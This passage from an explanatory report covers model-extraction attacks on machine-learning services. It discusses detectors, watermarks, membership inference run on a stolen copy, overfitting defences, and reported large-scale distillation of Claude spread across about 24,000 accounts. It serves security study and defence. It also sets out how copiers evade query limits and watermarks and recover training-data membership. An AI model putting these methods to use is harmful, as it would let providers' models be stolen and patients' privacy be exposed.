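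Juuti and colleagues suggest running PRADA on the user's device, inside hardware that isolates the model from the rest of the system. PRADA needs only a few megabytes of memory per user, and a device usually has one user, so an attacker has no other accounts to spread queries across. This works only if the owner cannot tamper with the hardware.

### Watermarks

A provider that can't prevent copying may still be able to prove it with a watermark. The provider trains the target to give secret, unusual answers to certain inputs, then checks whether a suspected copy gives them too. Suppose there are ten classes and 20 secret inputs, and an unrelated model has a 10% chance of giving each secret answer. The chance that it matches at least 15 is about one in 100 billion.

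But the watermark has to survive the copying. A copy learns only from the target's answers to the copier's queries, and synthetic queries are unlikely to include the secret inputs. Thesia and Suthar note that distillation often removes fragile watermarks. Newer designs therefore tie the watermark to the features that the target uses for its normal task, so that a copy is unlikely to learn the task without also learning the watermark.

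Even a durable watermark can identify a copy only after the theft, and only if the provider can query the suspected copy. The provider can do this if the thief opens a rival service, but not if the thief keeps the copy private and uses it to prepare transfer attacks.

### Learning about the training data from a copy

A copy also lets its owner run other attacks without sending further queries, so detectors and query limits can't stop them. Besides transfer attacks, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* lists attempts to recover the target's training data. A milder form is membership inference, which tries to determine whether a particular record was in that data. For a classifier trained on hospital records, this could reveal that someone was a patient.

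An attacker who sees only hard labels can use a record's distance from the decision boundary to guess whether it was in the training data, because an overfitted model tends to keep its training records farther from the boundary than new ones. Measuring this distance on the target can take about 10,000 queries per record. *LoMime* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) instead copies the target first and measures the distances on the copy. The paper states the decision rule in reverse, with closer records as members, which is probably a slip.

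The tests used three tabular datasets. The results table compares attacks on the copy with attacks on the target. AUC is the probability that an attack ranks a random training record above a random new one, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Data | Queries | Copy's fidelity | AUC using the copy | AUC using the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations visited | 100,000 | 91.3% | 0.896 | 0.892 |
| Purchases | 1 million | 96.2% | 0.865 | 0.873 |
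| Texas hospital stays | 1 million | 88.6% | 0.811 | 0.842 |

With a million queries, an attacker could test only about 100 records directly, but could test any number on the copy. Hiding probabilities therefore doesn't protect the training data from a patient attacker.

The experiment is less alarming for most image classifiers. The attacker started with real records, about a tenth as many as in the training set, so the attack wasn't data-free. Oksuz and colleagues also deliberately overfitted the targets, which had nearly perfect accuracy on their training records but only 54% to 66% on new ones. Mickisch and colleagues found that training and test images were about equally far from the boundary. Where that holds, the distance is little help in telling whether an image was used in training.

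Reducing overfitting is therefore a natural defence, and it can also benefit honest users. On the location data, a stronger penalty on large weights lowered the AUC on the copy from 0.896 to 0.830 and raised the target's test accuracy from 60.8% to 66.6%. Adding noise during training to formally limit the influence of any single record lowered the AUC to 0.735 at the strongest setting, and test accuracy fell by less than one point.

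### Documented copying of deployed services

The best-documented recent cases of large-scale copying are the campaigns against the language model Claude that Anthropic attributed to three Chinese laboratories in February 2026. *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks the 16 million exchanges down by company. DeepSeek accounted for over 150,000, aimed at Claude's reasoning; Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million, on reasoning, tool use and coding; and MiniMax for over 13 million, on coding and coordinating tools. Anthropic considers this a violation of its terms of service and regional restrictions (Fortune, 2026). These are accusations by Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter.

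The prompts in the campaigns were meaningful tasks, chosen for the abilities that the laboratories wanted, so the campaigns are not evidence that copying from noise works. In the tests on a commercial service described earlier, researchers themselves ran the attacks, against digit classifiers on Microsoft's Azure.

Anthropic's figures are more relevant to query volume. The 16 million exchanges are close to the 20 million queries that DFME needs, so traffic on this scale can get through a commercial service. They were spread over about 24,000 accounts, an average of only around 670 each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Millions of noise images would be harder to pass off as ordinary use than millions of programming tasks, if someone checks what the queries contain.
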